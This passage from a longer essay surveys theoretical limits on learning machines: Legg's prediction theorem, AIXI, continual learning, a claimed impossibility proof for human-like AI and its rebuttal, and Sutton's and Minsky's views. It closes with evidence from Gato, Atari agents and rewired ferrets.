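In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a simple program could at least learn every simple pattern. In his setting, a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each symbol before it appears. The predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity $K$ of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

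For any predictor $p$, we can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what $p$ expects:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n).$$

By construction, $p$ gets every symbol wrong. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is the length of those lines. Now suppose that $p$ could learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The opposite sequence must then be more complex than $n$, which gives

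$$K(p) > n - c.$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some complexity must therefore be about as complex as the most complex of them. The table shows two simple predictors that start by guessing 0, and the sequences they fail to learn.

| Predictor's guess | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| The last symbol again | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| The symbol before the last one | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |

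A person would see either pattern at once, but only because she isn't using these two predictors.

The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, but the required complexity is modest by the standards of modern software. Legg showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits can learn everything up to complexity $n$. For $n$ equal to a million, that is about 125 kilobytes, smaller than a typical digital photograph. However, Legg also estimated that beyond about 1,000 bits, ordinary mathematics can't prove that any particular program has this ability, so engineers looking for one would have to rely on experiments.

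A simple predictor can also learn some extremely complex sequences. If a random pattern of a million bits repeats forever, a short program that looks for repetition will learn it, even though the pattern has no short description.

Even more encouragingly, Legg's paper describes a short predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. This includes practically any sequence that a real machine could keep producing. After seeing $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, discards those that don't match the symbols so far, and uses the first that remains to predict the next symbol. It still fails on the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, but computing each symbol of that sequence requires running the predictor, which takes longer than the $2^n$ limit.

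So a simple algorithm can learn every practical sequence, given enormous amounts of time. After 100 symbols, this one might need $2^{101} \times 2^{101}$ steps, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$. Fast predictors have no such guarantee. Reversing each of a fast predictor's guesses produces a sequence that defeats it, and this takes almost no extra computation, so that sequence is also fast to compute. Legg's theorem leaves open whether a short and fast program could learn the patterns people encounter, few of which are designed to defeat it.

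### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this kind of prediction to an agent that acts. It builds on a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which a predictor considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. At step $k$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

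Each $q$ is a program that could describe the world. When a universal computer $U$ runs $q$ with the agent's actions $a$ as input, the output is everything the agent observes, $e$, including its rewards $r$. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI looks ahead to the last step $m$, assumes it will also choose well later, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

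This is a short description of a very general learner, but no computer can carry it out. Running AIXI would require determining which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Limiting the programs to $\ell$ bits and $t$ steps makes the agent computable, but it then needs about $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$ steps to choose each action. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a heavily simplified version that learned noughts and crosses and made progress at a form of Pac-Man.

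AIXI also depends on the assumption that simple worlds are more likely. Legg and Hutter made the same assumption in 2007 when they defined a machine's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the use of many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. A practical objection is that simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI predict that trying anything new leads to disaster, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prediction.

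### Never forgetting a task

Catastrophic forgetting has a theory of its own. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what it would take for a learner never to forget. They call a learner optimal if, after each new task, it still meets some standard on every task so far. Let $S_i$ be the set of all weight settings that meet the standard on task $i$. After $t$ tasks, the learner's weights $\theta_t$ must satisfy

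$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t.$$

In the courier model, deliveries take $w$ minutes per kilometre in town and $w + v$ on the motorway. Suppose each prediction may be off by 0.1, so $w$ must lie between 2.9 and 3.1, and $w + v$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights $w = 3$ and $v = -2$ satisfy both conditions. Now the company opens a ring road, where the model predicts $w + v/2$, which must lie between 2.05 and 2.25. The old weights give 2.0, which is too low, but $w = 3.1$ and $v = -2$ would satisfy all three conditions.

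A learner that had kept only its old weights couldn't tell which changes were safe. To be ready for any road, it has to remember the whole range of settings that still work, which is roughly what Knoblauch and colleagues mean by perfect memory. They also prove that if the sets can have complicated enough shapes, finding a setting that lies in all of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. (The courier's problem is easy because all its limits are straight lines.)

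These results assume that the next task can be almost anything and that a single failure on an old task counts as forgetting, so they don't settle whether a fast learner could keep nearly all its skills over a series of similar tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions with guarantees, and that no one had yet looked for such a solution in continual learning. They also think the need for memory explains why replaying old examples has generally worked better than protecting old weights.

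### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, made a more ambitious claim. They presented a proof that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with error-free examples of what people do in different situations and access to any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program $A$ of limited size that responds as a person might slightly more often than chance:

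$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, $B_s$ is the set of responses a person might give to it, and $B$ is the set of all possible responses. If people might give ten of 1,000 possible responses, the program has to beat 1% by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, but not too quickly.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies labelled examples and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Under standard assumptions, an earlier theorem shows that no practical method can always tell which is true. But if Dr. Ingenia had a working learning method, she could apply it to the examples, test the resulting program on new ones, and tell which case was true by whether it beat chance. So no such learning method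 can exist under those assumptions.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's systems are "decoys" that must differ from people in an enormous number of situations, however convincing they seem. Their proof is meant to hold even if human thought is easy to compute, because the hard part is finding the right program from examples.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* identifies a gap in the argument. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on some other sources. The argument's reasoning would also imply that no machine could learn the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones.

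Some sources are unlearnable, such as one that labels examples with a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern. But no one has shown that human behaviour is like this. People follow grammar, habits and the rules of chess, and a learning method can have inductive biases that suit such regularities. A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, even for a method with the right biases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn. High test scores can't prove this either, because the dispute is about how fast the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

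### The same limits for brains

If a computer program could, in principle, do whatever a brain does, the theorems apply to people too. Averaged over all possible worlds, a person would also get 50% of unseen cases right. A machine with an exact copy of the person's brain could produce a sequence that the person would always predict wrongly. People don't meet Knoblauch and colleagues' standard either. In the word-pair experiment, those who had learned a second list remembered only about half of the first.

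So these limits can't explain why an ordinary manager would have run Claudius's shop better. The explanation has to be something that people have and the machine lacks, such as relevant experience, a suitable inductive bias or a better way of keeping what they learn.

The claim by van Rooij and colleagues needs a separate answer because it concerns copying human behaviour from examples, which is not how evolution produced people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers the broader claim that no physical process can practically produce beings that use language as people do. The Earth has produced such beings, so if producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or human beings are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe, though few computer scientists do. Another possibility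 is that the task was never intractable in the form evolution faced. Children also learn much of their behaviour from the example of others, which suggests that such learning is practical for a learner with the right starting point.

This reply works only if brains compute. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no model we can build, with or without a computer, could capture human behaviour. They think people and their surroundings are too complex and changeable for us to derive such a model from past data. They also discount AI's rising test scores because models may have seen the questions in training and some tests are flawed.

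That objection to test scores is often fair, but it can't explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, since no training data contained a solution. However, the proof doesn't contradict Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, which is about open-ended environments and not pure mathematics. If they are right, machines face a barrier that people don't. Their case would rest on their account of complex systems, not on the theorems above.

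### Complex minds, simple methods

Richard Sutton made the best-known case for simple learning methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, and that general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, a program that relied on searching a huge number of positions beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

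Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover and store those contents, rather than try to write them down. Legg's repeating pattern is a small example of how this can work, since a short program learns a complex pattern.

A change in computer vision supports Sutton's argument but also shows how much data his approach can require. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in 2012, apply the same small detector everywhere in a picture, so a network that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can find it in another. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a network with much less of this structure. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million,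 because the extra data made up for the missing built-in knowledge. A company with 300 million pictures can rely on data in this way, but a robot with 200 recordings of each chore has too few examples.

Sutton and Khurram Javed add that learning must never stop. Their big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues explain in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that a small agent can't store everything, so it has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

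Suppose a road took three minutes per kilometre for 100 days and has taken two since a repair. A learner that averages all its measurements predicts 2.91 minutes ten days after the repair and 2.50 after 100 days. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new measurement predicts 2.35 and 2.00. The second learner adapts much faster, but random delays will keep shifting its estimate.

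*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent is always part of the world it tries to predict, and proves in a formal model that the agent remains constrained however large it becomes. AIXI avoids this constraint only because it is defined as being outside the world, with unlimited computing power.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on the same underlying picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation might work in the real world without learning anything more. The big world hypothesis seems a safer assumption for a shopkeeper, whose customers keep changing their minds. But it doesn't imply that an agent's weights must change, since the agent can also adapt through its notes. Sutton and Javed want more than adaptation through notes, and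 told Sequoia Capital that their goal is to build a continually learning system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### Many mechanisms and built-in knowledge

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as many small processes, none intelligent by itself, and thought that intelligence came from their variety rather than from one perfect principle. Variety is useful in engineering because a system with several ways of representing a problem can switch when one fails, while a system with a single method may get stuck.

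In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they begin with some understanding of objects and other minds, build new ideas from familiar parts, and look for causes. One of their examples was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network practised for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as a professional games tester, but earned less than a tenth of the tester's score.

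Lake had earlier tested such built-in knowledge on handwritten characters. People saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to pick out the same character from 20 drawn by someone else. They were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a program that represented characters as combinations of pen strokes and 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. The knowledge of strokes greatly reduced the number of examples the program needed, but the researchers had to supply it, and it would not help the program recognise mushrooms.

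The Atari gap has since narrowed. In 2021 the program EfficientZero beat the median human score across 26 games after about two hours of practice at each. It had no built-in knowledge of igloos or ice. It learned to predict the effects of its actions in each game and then planned ahead, as AlphaZero does. The result shows that a better general method can sometimes replace built-in knowledge, though Atari games are much simpler than housework.

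### One recipe with many additions

Modern AI offers some direct evidence for Sutton's side. Training a network to predict the next item in a sequence works for text, images and robot movements. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks. With one set of weights, it could hold a conversation, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. This method also takes little code. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, is about 600 lines, excluding software libraries.

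However, Gato was mediocre at many of its tasks, and it learned most of its control skills by imitating programs that researchers had trained separately for each task. Gato shows that one method can learn many skills from recordings, but not that the method can discover skills or keep adding new ones.

The systems in the earlier cases also need much more than next-item prediction, including reinforcement learning and notes. The Riemann proof relied on Lean, and the household robots relied on separate weight adjustments for different groups of chores.

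People use pencils and calculators without having evolved special mechanisms for them, so using tools isn't in itself evidence against a simple algorithm. It matters more who makes the tool and decides when to use it. Astra showed what a general learner can do when it wrote its own route-finding program for the maze game, whereas engineers supplied something a robot hadn't learned when they decided which adjustments it should use for each chore. Researchers could test whether such help is only temporary by removing it from successive generations of a system. If the loss in performance kept shrinking as the systems trained on more data, Sutton's argument would gain support. If the loss stayed the same, the additions would look more like the mechanisms Minsky had in mind.

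### Rewired ferrets

Some of the most striking evidence that a general learning method can work comes from the brain. Starting in the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally receives signals from the ears. As the animals grew up, many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

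In 2000 Sur's team reported that the ferrets could also use these signals. The researchers had rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound, but showed the light only to the normal side. When the researchers later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light, so the auditory cortex had apparently learned to process visual signals.

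This suggests that different areas of the cortex share much of the same learning machinery and that their input largely determines what they learn. But the rewired cortex had a less orderly map of line angles than a normal visual cortex, and the animals saw less sharply with it. The operation also had to take place very early in life, and it left intact whatever structure the genes had already provided.

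The cortex is also only part of the brain. The hippocampus learns much faster, and the cerebellum, which helps to correct movements, has a different structure and probably learns in yet another way. The genome has room for many such mechanisms. The brain is therefore better evidence that learning rules can be general than that one rule is enough. But a small set of learning rules might still be short enough to write down.
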